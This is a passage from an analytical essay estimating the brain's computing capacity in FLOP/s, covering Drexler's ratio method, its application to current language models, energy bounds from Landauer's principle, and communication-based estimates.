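All three cases are tasks that machines could already do in 2017, which may bias the result. If some of the brain's other abilities need far more computing for the same amount of neural activity, they would be missing from the list because the available hardware couldn't yet handle them. R would then be too high for the brain as a whole.

An extreme example shows how much the choice of task can affect the estimate. Suppose that multiplying two five-digit numbers on paper takes a person a minute and uses 1 percent of the brain's activity. A computer needs one FLOP for the multiplication, or 1/60 of a FLOP per second. Dividing this rate by the 1 percent gives a whole-brain capacity of less than 2 FLOP/s. This is absurdly low because the brain is badly suited to arithmetic. Moravec had tried to avoid this problem by choosing a task that he thought both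 the retina and the software did efficiently.

Drexler's tasks are much better choices than multiplication, though not equally good. Animals have been recognising objects for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has had time to make their vision efficient. People have been speaking for a far shorter time, and each translator has to learn to translate written sentences. If the brain does these tasks inefficiently, the machine's advantage on them is weaker evidence of the brain's capacity for other work. This argument gives the most weight to the image case, which has the lowest R of the three when the corrected estimate of its computation is used.

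Another objection is that a collection of narrow skills may not add up to general ability. A thousand services could each match a small part of the brain and still be unable to plan a research project together. Drexler answers elsewhere in his report that people and organisations also achieve difficult things by coordinating specialised parts, and that broad capabilities can often be built in the same way. Coordination takes computation that none of his three cases includes, but the brain presumably devotes some of its activity to coordination too. Leaving it out shouldn't change R by much unless coordinating machine services takes far more computation per unit of equivalent neural activity than recognising images does.

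The comparison also excludes learning. Inception's weights stayed fixed while it classified images, and Drexler's measure of neural activity leaves out the formation of long-term memories. Adam Marblestone, a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that all the brain's neurons and synapses might be there to help it find solutions while learning. If so, a machine could match an adult's performance with much less computing than the brain's structure suggests, but might still be unable to learn as a brain does.

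### Peak speed and memory

Drexler admits that FLOP/s are an imperfect measure of hardware, but argues that his ratios roughly account for other limits, such as memory bandwidth, because he only compares similar systems doing similar tasks. However, he calculates the machine fraction by dividing the operations a task needs by the machine's peak speed, rather than by measuring the share of the machine's time the task takes in practice, so his ratios leave out those limits. A program that achieves only 10 percent of the peak uses ten times as much of the machine as he assumes, so its R is a tenth of his figure.

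How far a program falls short of peak speed depends on how often it can reuse the data it fetches. The V100 chips in Drexler's reference machine stay busy only if they perform roughly a hundred operations on each byte fetched. Inception reaches that level fairly easily because it applies the same weights at many points in an image. A speech service can reach it by processing many speakers together and using each weight it fetches for all of them. With a single speaker there is much less reuse, and a program could easily run at 1 percent of peak speed. At that rate, Drexler's R of 1,000 for speech would be 10, and the corrected value would be 1 or 2.

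The issue is more serious for a machine meant to work like one person than for a service with thousands of users. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a model with 10^14 synapses that has to fetch about one byte for each operation. It would need 10^14 bytes a second, while an RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia released in 2022, provides 10^12. The commenter concludes that running the model would take 100 of these cards, and that their speed at dense arithmetic would be useless for it. The commenter accepts that the brain probably stores less than 10^14 bytes of information, but argues that a circuit designed to run efficiently won't also store its information in the most compact form.

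By this standard, Drexler's reference machine falls well short of a brain. Its eight V100s can together fetch about 7 × 10^12 bytes a second, so about fourteen such machines would be needed. But the commenter's figure depends on matching each synapse with a stored number, which is the kind of correspondence Drexler set out to avoid. His cases suggest that software can perform a brain region's tasks with far fewer stored numbers than the region has synapses. He estimates that Inception's task needs a thousandth of the brain. That fraction would have at least 10^11 synapses, while the network has only a few million weights. The comparison again depends on whether the network does everything that this thousandth of the brain can do.

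### Training and the hardware overhang

Drexler's comparison covers only the running of finished systems, and he deals with training separately. He estimates that the image and speech systems each took about 10^19 FLOP to train and the translation system about 10^21. On a 1 PFLOP/s machine, that works out as:

10^19 FLOP ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s = 10^4 seconds, or just under 3 hours

10^21 FLOP ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

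Both times are for training at peak speed, and at a third of that speed they would be about 8 hours and 5 weeks. People take months or years to learn to recognise objects, understand speech or translate a language, so training would still be fast by human standards.

The comparison makes the machine look somewhat better than it should, because by Drexler's own estimate the machine has far more computing power than a brain. A brain with a capacity of 10^13 FLOP/s would need 10^8 seconds, or about three years, to perform the 10^21 FLOP used to train the translation system, even if it did nothing else. A child learning a second language devotes only part of the brain's activity to the task. The machine therefore trained quickly because it was large, and it probably used much more computation than a person does to learn something similar. Drexler acknowledges that the networks of the time needed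 enormous amounts of data and generalised poorly, and says that his comparison is only about speed. He expects better methods to narrow the gap, since people can learn from a single example and any software with broad human abilities will have to do so too.

Drexler doesn't think his conclusion would be undermined if training took a lot of computation. Developers can use much more than 1 PFLOP/s for training, and they can train separate skills in parallel. He also cites a 2018 study which found that more complex tasks can be trained efficiently on more processors at once. Most importantly, developers can train a system once and copy it as often as they like, while each person has to learn a skill separately. With Drexler's figures, translating 10 billion sentences takes as much computation as training the translation system did. One translator working at a sentence a second would take more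 than 300 years to do this, but a single 1 PFLOP/s machine could run 10,000 of them at once and finish in about 12 days. After a few months, training would account for a small part of the total computation per sentence.

This makes the hardware overhang a question about running costs. If R is 100, and someone writes software that uses hardware as efficiently as Drexler's three systems do, a $150,000 machine could do the work of 100 people at human speed, for $1,500 of hardware each. It might instead do one person's work 100 times faster, if the steps can run in parallel. If R is 0.01, the hardware to match a single person would cost $15 million. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, which corresponds to an R of at least 1. He and Drexler therefore agree that a machine of this size is probably big enough, but disagree about how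 much capacity would be left over.

Hardware has become cheaper since 2017. A $30,000 H100 provides about 10^15 FLOP/s, so even if R were 1, a small company could now afford human-level capacity. Drexler expects "substantially superhuman computational capacity" to be available by the time anyone develops software with broad abilities. His evidence makes that plausible, but an overhang also depends on the software. Developers usually build the most capable system their hardware can support, and the first program with broad abilities might use hundreds or thousands of times more computing power than an efficient one. It could then need all the available hardware at first, and the overhang would appear only as later versions became more efficient.

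## Drexler's method applied to current AI models

Drexler predicted in 2019 that by the time software with broad abilities appeared, affordable hardware would have much more computing capacity than a brain. Large language models, which generate text one piece at a time, can now write programs, analyse contracts and hold conversations. Some developers publish enough detail to show how much computing their models need. Whether these models fit the prediction depends heavily on how much text they generate before answering.

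### The cost of conversation

Mistral's largest model, Mistral Large 4, is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its stored weights, or parameters, for each token (a word or part of a word). According to Mistral (2026), the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active at a time. A token takes about 10^11 FLOP, assuming one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. A person speaking at an assumed 180 words a minute produces about four tokens a second. The calculation below is new and uses Drexler's formula.

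52 × 10^9 active parameters × 2 FLOP × 4 tokens per second = 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP/s

4.2 × 10^11 ÷ 10^15 = 4.2 × 10^-4 of a 1 PFLOP/s machine

Dividing the brain fraction by this machine fraction gives R. If equivalent work takes 1 percent of the brain's activity, R is 24, which implies that the whole brain is equivalent to 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. If it takes 10 percent, R is 240, which implies 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

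Drexler assumed that translation alone does the work of 1 percent of the brain. A model that also writes software and answers medical questions presumably does the work of a larger part, yet Mistral Large 4 needs only about four times the FLOP/s that he estimated for Google's translation system. Drexler has since said that language models strengthen his conclusion because they extend the comparison to more obviously cognitive tasks.

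A sceptic could argue for a smaller fraction by treating each parameter as a synapse. The model has 0.3 to 0.6 percent as many parameters as AI Impacts estimates the brain has synapses. That would put R between 8 and 14, so the machine would still have more computing power than the brain. But Drexler's method was meant to avoid this kind of matching.

The same calculation works for other models whose developers release their weights. The sizes below come from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, except the figure of 52 billion, which is Mistral's own. The scores come from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's general index of ability, and Mistral's score is for a preview version.

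| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Index score | R at 1% of the brain | R at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 552 billion | 39 | 78 | 780 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 billion | 320 billion | 42 | 69 | 690 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 billion | 753 billion | 45 | 31 | 310 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 billion | 1.0 trillion | 46 | 30 | 300 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 36 | 26 | 260 |
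| Mistral Large 4 | 52 billion | 1.05 trillion | 38 | 24 | 240 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 2.8 trillion | 44 | 12 | 120 |

Models that use more computation per token don't reliably score higher. GLM-5.3-Flash beats Mistral's preview with about a third of the active parameters, and Kimi K3 scores two points higher than GLM-5.3-Flash with nearly six times as many. The computation a particular model uses is therefore a poor guide to the minimum its abilities require.

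These figures leave out attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with the earlier text. Attention adds little computation in a short conversation, but the amount grows with the length of the text. In a standard model with 60 layers, each comparing lists of 8,000 numbers, attention would take as much computation as the parameters once the text reached about 54,000 tokens. At a million tokens, the most that Mistral Large 4 accepts, it would take nearly 20 times as much and reduce R from 24 to about 1. For this reason, many developers use forms of attention that need less computation, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

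### Reasoning tokens

Many current models generate a long passage of reasoning before they answer. Users often see only a summary of it or nothing, but each reasoning token takes as much computation to generate as a token in the answer. The R column for a 1 percent brain fraction also shows how many tokens, hidden and visible, each model could generate per spoken token before R fell to 1. For Mistral Large 4 the limit is 24, or 240 if the brain fraction is 10 percent.

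If the model generated 1,000 hidden tokens for each visible one, it would need 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker. R would be 0.024 at a brain fraction of 1 percent and 0.24 at 10 percent. On these assumptions, the 1 PFLOP/s machine has less capacity than a brain, contrary to Drexler's conclusion.

The best available measurement suggests a much lower ratio. Artificial Analysis ran its index on a smaller model, Mistral Small 4, with and without reasoning. According to a repost of the results by OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, the model generated about 52 million tokens with reasoning, 13 times the 4 million it generated without. Its score rose from 19 to 27 with reasoning. If Mistral Large 4 also generated 13 times as many tokens when reasoning, R would be 1.8 at 1 percent and 18 at 10 percent.

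One model's ratio on one set of tests is weak evidence, and ratios of 1,000 do occur when a model works at length on a question with a very short answer. But comparing such a case with the speed of speech is misleading, because a person would also have to think before answering.

### Counting working time

Drexler defined the machine's cost at a human rate of completing tasks. For a conversation, that rate is roughly the speed of speech. For a mathematical problem it depends on how long a person takes to solve the problem, however few words the solution contains. The calculation then becomes:

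R = brain fraction × seconds a person needs × 10^15 ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens processed)

Suppose Mistral Large 4 generates 5,000 hidden tokens and then a five-token answer. If a person would need ten minutes to solve the problem, the model processes about eight tokens for each second of human work, and R is 12 at a brain fraction of 1 percent. If the person already knows the answer and can say it in a little over a second, R is 0.024. R differs by a factor of nearly 500 between the two cases, even though the number of hidden tokens per visible token is the same.

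R stays above 1 as long as the model processes fewer than 96 tokens per second of human working time, or 960 if the brain fraction is 10 percent. For a job that takes a person eight hours, these limits come to 2.8 million and 28 million tokens. They include both the tokens the model reads and the tokens it writes, since both take about the same arithmetic per token.

Published prices give a rough estimate of how many tokens current models use per task. Running the preview of Mistral Large 4 on the Artificial Analysis index cost $0.57 per task at launch prices, according to Tom's Hardware. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens of output and $0.70 per million tokens of new input. At those rates, $0.57 pays for at most 270,000 tokens of output, 810,000 tokens of new input, or a mixture of the two. Input that the model has processed recently costs a tenth as much as new input, because the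 provider can store the results and skip most of the arithmetic.

At a brain fraction of 10 percent, R would be above 1 if a person needed more than about 5 minutes for an average task in the all-output case, or 14 minutes in the all-input case. At 1 percent, these thresholds would rise to 47 minutes and 2 hours 20 minutes. A thorough test would record both the model's tokens and the time skilled people take on the same tasks. Without those paired measurements, we can only say that the comparison favours the machine on tasks that take people a long time, such as reading a large set of documents or debugging a program. The brain does best by comparison on questions that people can answer at a glance but a model has to reason about for thousands of tokens.

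The choice of brain fraction also matters more here than it did for image classification. Someone concentrating on a difficult problem still uses much of the brain for seeing, controlling the body and other processes that contribute little to the solution. But the planning, memory and language that the work requires probably take more than 1 percent of the brain's activity. The figure of 10 percent is a guess, but it is more plausible for an hour of professional work than for translating a sentence.

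### Memory and shared machines

Drexler's 2017 reference machine did not have enough memory to run Mistral Large 4, though its arithmetic speed would have been enough for 2,400 conversations with the model at once. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that the model takes up about 610 gigabytes even after compression to roughly four bits per parameter. The machine's eight V100 chips had 128 gigabytes in total. Some compressed versions are as small as 233 gigabytes, but nobody has published measurements of how much ability they lose.

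A mixture of experts saves arithmetic but not memory. Mistral Large 4 uses about 5 percent of its parameters for each token, but the machine has to hold all of them in memory because the next token may use different ones. If the model used every parameter for every token, it would need 20 times as much arithmetic, and R for ordinary conversation would fall from 24 to 1.2. Drexler's formula counts the saving in arithmetic but not the extra memory.

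Lautier says Mistral recommends four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 GPUs. At 16-bit precision, four B200s have about nine times the peak speed of the 2017 machine. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, they cost about as much as that machine did, not counting a server to hold them. A laboratory with roughly Drexler's original budget could therefore afford to run the model now, but could not have in 2017.

For a single user, most of this arithmetic would go unused. The machine has to fetch about 30 gigabytes of active parameters for every token, and four B200s together can fetch about 32,000 gigabytes a second. That limits one conversation to about 1,060 tokens a second, which uses only 1.2 percent of the peak arithmetic. If R is based on the machine's time instead of its peak FLOP/s, it falls from 24 to 0.3 at a 1 percent brain fraction, and from 240 to 3 at 10 percent.

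A commenter on the Alignment Forum objected to estimates in FLOP/s because of this limit on memory bandwidth, and the objection is largely right for a machine with one user. However, a single copy could still run at many times human speed. Without reasoning, it could produce 1,060 visible tokens a second, 265 times the speed of speech. If it generated 13 tokens for each visible one, it could produce about 80 visible tokens a second. With 1,000 hidden tokens for each visible one, it would produce about one visible token a second, which is slower than a human speaker. Real systems would be slower in all these cases because the chips also have to exchange data.

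Companies avoid much of the waste by serving many users together. This is harder with a mixture of experts, because each parameter is used for only about one token in 20. To keep the arithmetic units of four B200s busy, a provider would need to process one token from each of roughly 1,600 conversations at a time. It would also need memory for the earlier text in every conversation, so large services spread a model over more GPUs.

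Mistral's prices put a rough limit on the remaining waste. A million tokens take about 10^17 FLOP, which an H100 could perform in 104 seconds at its peak speed. If the chip costs $30,000 and lasts four years, those 104 seconds cost 2.5 cents. Mistral charges $2.10, or 85 times as much. Even if idle hardware accounted for the whole difference, R would be about 0.3 at 1 percent and 3 at 10 percent. Part of the price must cover electricity, staff and other equipment, so the true values of R for a shared service are probably higher, unless Mistral sells at a loss.

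### Tasks that models fail

A low running cost matters little if the model can't do the work. Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* lists results for six current models on tasks that require many steps. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model has to finish a job by typing commands into a computer, they scored between 14 and 60 percent. On a benchmark of legal work, the best score was 16 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the six on the general index, got 5 percent. The models failed most of the legal tasks and many of the others, but there are no human scores to show whether people would do better.

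Failures increase the computation needed for each success. If a model succeeds 40 percent of the time, each attempt has the same chance, and someone can recognise a correct result, then a success takes 2.5 attempts on average and R falls by a factor of 2.5. This correction doesn't work when a model keeps failing because it lacks a skill, since more attempts won't help. R has no meaningful value for a task that the machine can't do at any speed.

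Better training can raise a model's success rate and reduce the computation it uses per task without making the model larger. Lautier reports that Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks after releasing the preview, and that its score on Terminal-Bench rose from 28 to 41 percent. The finished version also used 47 percent fewer tokens per task on average, apparently compared with the preview. If both changes applied to the same tasks, the computation per success would have fallen by almost two-thirds. The computation a new model uses may therefore reflect how well its developers have trained it so far more than how much computing the tasks require.

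### Models of unknown size

The strongest models are missing from this comparison because their developers don't publish parameter counts. Prices are a possible but poor substitute. Journal du Net gives GPT-6 Astra's price as $50 per million tokens of output, about 12 times Mistral's full price and 24 times Mistral's launch price. If computation rose in proportion to price, Astra's R for ordinary conversation would be 1 to 2 at a brain fraction of 1 percent and 10 to 20 at 10 percent. Reasoning would reduce R further.

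However, OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Luna costs $0.50 per million tokens and has almost the same index score as the preview of Mistral Large 4, which cost at least four times as much. Prices depend on competition and profit as well as computation, so Astra may use much less computing than an estimate from its price would give. A published parameter count for Astra would settle this, but not how many tokens it needs per task.

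### How the prediction turned out

Drexler would have been wrong if the first programs with broad abilities had needed all of their developers' hardware. Mistral Large 4 is a useful test because Mistral trained it on a cluster that was fairly small for a leading developer, with 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs according to Journal du Net. At about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, these chips have a combined peak of 9.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

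If arithmetic speed were the only limit, that cluster could run the finished model in 23 million simultaneous conversations at the speed of speech. If the model generated 13 tokens for each visible one, the cluster could run 1.8 million conversations. With 1,000 hidden tokens for each visible one, it could run about 23,000, or more than 450 if it reached only 2 percent of its peak speed, as the large brain simulations did. So the developer had enough hardware for hundreds of copies even on assumptions that make R much less than 1 for a single PFLOP/s machine.

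The cluster also exceeds most estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain's performance. It has nearly 100 times the 10^17 FLOP/s at the top of Carlsmith's range. However, it would be far too small for a detailed electrical emulation, which needs 10^22 FLOP/s in Sandberg and Bostrom's table, or 10^21 with the units corrected. Drexler was therefore right that developers would have plenty of hardware, if current models count as software with broad abilities. If their failures on long tasks mean they don't count, the prediction is still open, and software that does meet his description could need much more computation per task.

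His more specific claim, that an affordable machine would do human-level work at superhuman speed, has held up less consistently. It is true of Mistral Large 4 in conversation and probably true of many tasks the model can complete that would take a person an hour. But it is false for questions that a person can answer immediately and the model can answer only after thousands of tokens of reasoning.

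## Bounds from energy and communication

A human brain uses about 20 watts, and physics limits how much computing any device can do with that much power. The limit doesn't depend on how neurons work, so it might hold even if the usual counts of synapses and spikes are badly wrong. Carlsmith calls this the limit method. He also describes a communication method, which compares how much information brains and computers move.

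Some physical limits are too loose to be useful. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations per second, and that at this limit its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. A limit on erasing information is much tighter.

### Landauer's principle

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always costs energy. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a program resets it to 0. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy has fallen. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell lost, and they gain it as heat. The minimum is k × T × ln 2 joules per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. For the brain, the surroundings are the skull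 and blood, at about 310 kelvin:

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 = 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

20 watts ÷ 3 × 10^-21 joules = 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second

Sandberg's 2016 version of this calculation gave 1.6 × 10^22, because he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. That would be the minimum at about 136 kelvin, far below body temperature.

Twenty watts is a high estimate of the power the brain uses for signaling. Most estimates of its total energy use are between 10 and 20 watts, and perhaps a quarter to two-fifths of that maintains the cells instead of carrying signals. Hard thinking barely changes the total. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) reports an analysis in which brains working on a task used 5 percent more energy than resting ones.

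David Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts the calculation as a first pass but thinks a rigorous version would be a large research project, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). Landauer's formula assumes two equally likely states and surroundings at one temperature, while the brain constantly takes in new information and performs many computations at once. Wolpert still considers the result a serious problem for claims that matching the brain takes much more than 10^22 FLOP/s.

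### From erasures to FLOP/s

An ordinary FLOP erases bits because it turns two numbers into one. A computer that adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81, can't recover the original two numbers. An 8-bit FLOP erases at least 8 bits, so 7 × 10^21 erasures per second would allow at most 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Current digital multipliers erase at least 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

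These figures apply to a digital computer running on 20 watts. The brain may work differently, and some of its operations could erase few bits but take a digital computer many FLOP to reproduce. Factoring the product of two primes shows that this is possible in principle. Each product has only one pair of prime factors, so replacing the product with its factors loses no information, but a conventional computer needs a great many FLOP to find them.

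In theory, a machine can do any computation in reversible steps, which preserve enough information to recover their inputs. For example, an adder that computes 58 + 23 = 81 can recover the 23 if it keeps the 58 along with the 81. Once it finishes, the machine can copy its answer and run the calculation backwards to clear the intermediate results. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* (2020), Christiano says the extra work is "not that bad", and that the energy needed to erase bits therefore sets no upper limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. Wolpert disagrees, arguing that reusing a reversible computer requires erasing everything it stored, including the original input, which cancels the energy savings.

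Christiano seems to have the better argument. If running the computation backwards clears the intermediate results, only the inputs and answers are left to erase, and these can be small. Sarpeshkar estimates that the retina receives 36 gigabits per second. Erasing all of that at Landauer's minimum would take about 10^-10 watts.

Carlsmith agrees that Landauer's principle alone doesn't settle the question, but he thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain requires more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This follows if a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average and one FLOP is enough to reproduce what that operation contributes. The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel seemed to expect this. Kaplan's reason was that computing systems rarely do much with a bit before erasing it. Christiano finds that argument less convincing, because evolution could have relied on reversible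 components from the start if they were available. He gives the example of proteins that multiply large matrices directly. Landauer's principle would restrict them to reversible multiplications, which are just as useful for deep learning.

The energy use of the brain's known parts is better evidence. A molecule of ATP, which supplies most of a cell's energy, releases about 36 times Landauer's minimum for a bit. A spike in the cortex uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules. The brain also wastes energy because it has to boost its signals above the noise and relies on diffusion to carry them. Christiano would bet that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. Carlsmith calculates that 20 watts can supply at most 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. At ten per FLOP, the brain would do the equivalent of no more than 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

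As Carlsmith admits, this argument hardly uses Landauer's principle. It rests on a judgment about biological machinery, which could be wrong if neurons contain a very efficient process that nobody has found. Ribosomes, which assemble proteins, operate within one or two orders of magnitude of Landauer's minimum, although Wolpert expects neurons to be much less efficient. Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratory, told Carlsmith that nearly reversible processes might play a role in the brain's computing, but that he saw no evidence of anything in biology like what engineers in his field are trying to build.

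### What the energy bound rules out

If one FLOP per erasure is enough, matching the brain's performance can't require the 10^25 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom give for level 6, or the higher figures they give for levels 7 to 10. Level 4 is well below the limit. Level 5 is close to it. The printed figure for level 5, 10^22, is slightly above the limit, and the corrected figure, 10^21, is below it. Christiano's argument from ATP would rule out level 5 too.

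The chemistry in the more detailed levels may still matter to thought. The bound implies only that a machine could reproduce the chemistry's contribution to performance without recalculating every concentration 10,000 times a second.

An emulation that did recalculate them could need far more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Molecules in a living brain diffuse and react without anyone computing the result, but a program has to calculate each change. Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that emulating the brain could therefore take substantially more computing power than reproducing its computation. For example, a V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at a billion clock ticks per second. At one FLOP per transistor per tick, simulating it would take 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip itself can do.

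Ordinary hardware also uses far more energy per operation than Landauer's minimum. The most efficient supercomputer on the June list from TOP500 (2024) achieved 72.7 billion FLOP/s per watt. At that efficiency, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s would require 96 gigawatts, nearly five billion times the power a brain uses. A level 6 emulation would require about 140,000 gigawatts.

### Merkle's estimate from nerve impulses

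Merkle's 1989 article uses the actual energy cost of sending a signal instead of a theoretical minimum. Many axons have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and a nerve impulse jumps from one gap to the next. The membrane stores charge like a capacitor, and each jump discharges it. Merkle estimates a capacitance of 3 × 10^-13 farads for the exposed membrane at a small gap and twice that for the insulated millimetre beside it. With a voltage of 0.11 volts, the calculation is:

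½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² = 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump

10 watts ÷ 5 × 10^-15 joules = 2 × 10^15 jumps per second

He put the brain's total consumption at 25 watts and rounded it down to 10, since much of the energy does no useful computing.

To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in a row if each adds a delay of one millisecond. The signal probably travels about 100 millimetres in that time, so Merkle assumed one synapse per millimetre. On that assumption, the brain could perform 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second. He also multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10^16, and estimated 10^12 to 10^14 from the retina. Overall, he concluded that the brain performs 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second.

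The weakest part of Merkle's estimate is the distance between synapses. Merkle follows a signal along a single path, but a spike travels down many branches and reaches thousands of synapses. At one synapse per millimetre, a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses on its axon would need one to ten metres of axon. If the synapses are closer together, the same energy can deliver spikes to more of them. But Merkle also leaves out the energy that synapses use, and including it would lower the estimate.

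Lennie's 2003 figure for the total energy cost of a cortical spike, which Carlsmith quotes, makes it possible to avoid guessing the distance:

2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules × 10^-19 joules = 2.4 × 10^-10 joules per spike

10 watts ÷ 2.4 × 10^-10 joules = 4 × 10^10 spikes per second

4 × 10^10 × 1,000 to 10,000 synapses = 4 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^14 synapse operations per second

The result is 5 to 50 times lower than Merkle's figure from nerve impulses, but still within his final range. It may be somewhat low because spikes in the brain's many small granule cells probably use less energy than cortical ones. Neither calculation shows how many FLOP a synapse operation is equivalent to.

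### Energy for computing and energy for communication

*Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* separates the energy the cortex uses for computing from the energy it uses to send signals, estimating 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. With 0.1 watts instead of the whole brain's 20, Landauer's principle allows about 3 × 10^19 bit erasures per second. The paper also finds that neurons compute about 10^8 times less efficiently than the ideal. If that ideal is Landauer's minimum, the limit falls to about 3 × 10^11 bits per second, or about 20 for each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons.

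This is much too low to use as a FLOP/s estimate. The audit also predicts that a neuron needs 2,000 to 2,500 synaptic transmissions to fire once. Even at one FLOP per transmission, a model would need thousands of FLOP to produce a single spike, which carries only a few bits.

The division between computing and communication also depends heavily on definitions. The audit counts spikes as communication. Carlsmith cites a 2012 energy budget for the cortex by Howarth and colleagues, in which synapses use 44 percent of the energy, spikes 16 percent, resting voltages 15 percent and cell maintenance 25 percent. If everything that happens at a synapse counts as computing, computing takes nearly half the energy, so 0.1 watts is not a safe basis for a tighter bound.

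Computers also spend much of their energy moving data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10^-14 joules) for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. This is a good reason to compare brains and computers on communication as well as arithmetic.

### Traversed edges per second

Traversed edges per second, or TEPS, measures how fast a computer can follow connections in a network. In the benchmark, the computer creates a large random graph, a set of points joined by lines called edges, and searches through it. The score is the number of edges it follows per second. Nobody can run this test on a brain, but AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* points out that the brain is already a graph. Its neurons are the points, its synapses are the edges, and a spike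 crosses an edge when it arrives at a synapse. AI Impacts multiplies its estimates of the number of synapses and the average firing rate:

1.8 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 1.8 × 10^13 TEPS

3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 2 spikes per second = 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

To convert TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers. On average they achieved 1.7 billion TEPS (1.7 GTEPS) for every 10^12 FLOP/s (one TFLOP/s). If brains have the same ratio, the range is:

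1.8 × 10^13 TEPS ÷ 1.7 GTEPS per TFLOP/s = 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s

6.4 × 10^14 TEPS ÷ 1.7 GTEPS per TFLOP/s = 3.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s

AI Impacts (2015) published a slightly lower range, 0.9 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17, because its calculation, given in a footnote, uses the median ratio of 1.9 as the divisor instead of the mean.

This repeats Kurzweil's multiplication, since the brain's TEPS is the number of spikes through synapses per second. The ratio of 1.7 amounts to assuming about 590 FLOP per spike arrival. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for synaptic transmission, based on models of what a synapse does, whereas the 590 reflects the design of eight supercomputers.

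AI Impacts says it has not investigated whether brains have a similar ratio, and the ratio may not be stable among computers. HPCG is another benchmark in which moving data is usually the bottleneck. In the HPCG Benchmark rankings, El Capitan scores 17.4 PFLOP/s and Fugaku 16.0, although El Capitan is four times as fast on the standard arithmetic benchmark. Applying Fugaku's ratio of arithmetic speed to HPCG score to El Capitan would therefore underestimate El Capitan's arithmetic speed by a factor of almost four. Christiano also notes that the GPUs used for AI do more computing per unit of communication than traditional processors, so the estimate depends on which type of computer the brain is compared with.

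Christiano's own comparison gives a lower estimate. If a neuron fires about once a second and its timing is precise to a millisecond, each spike can arrive at any of 1,000 moments and so carries about 10 bits. He estimates that the brain sends about 10^11 bytes per second over short distances and 10^9 over long ones. A V100 moves 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory, 10 times the brain's short-distance figure, and 3 × 10^11 to and from other chips, 300 times the long-distance figure. If the brain's computing is in proportion to its communication, it performs at most about 10^14 FLOP/s, the same as the V100.

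This is roughly 100 to 4,000 times lower than the estimate from TEPS. A major reason is that Christiano counts each spike's information once, while TEPS counts the spike again at every synapse it reaches. Comparing memory instead gives a much higher figure of 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. This is the combined speed of 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, whose total memory equals the brain's at one byte per synapse. Carlsmith did not check the communication estimates in detail and gives them little weight.

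## How far the estimates disagree, and why

AI Impacts reports published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. The lowest is Merkle's bottom figure from the retina. The highest comes from the physicist Jack Tuszynski, who in 2006 treated parts of the cell's internal skeleton as computing elements. The philosopher Paul Thagard made a similar argument about proteins in 2002. AI Impacts took these figures from an appendix to the 2008 roadmap and warns that some of them don't look credible.

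Much of the spread arises because the estimates answer different questions. Some are of the computing needed to match a brain's performance, and others are of the computing needed to copy a brain. The table lists these separately. Where an author doesn't say which one they mean, the table uses the most natural reading. Some authors count bits or synaptic operations, and the table treats each as one FLOP.

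| Estimate | Question | Method | FLOP/s | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1958 | Match | Signals per neuron | 10^11 | A neuron handles 14 bits a second |
| Merkle, 1989 | Match | Scaling from the retina | 10^12 to 10^14 | Number of neurons in the brain |
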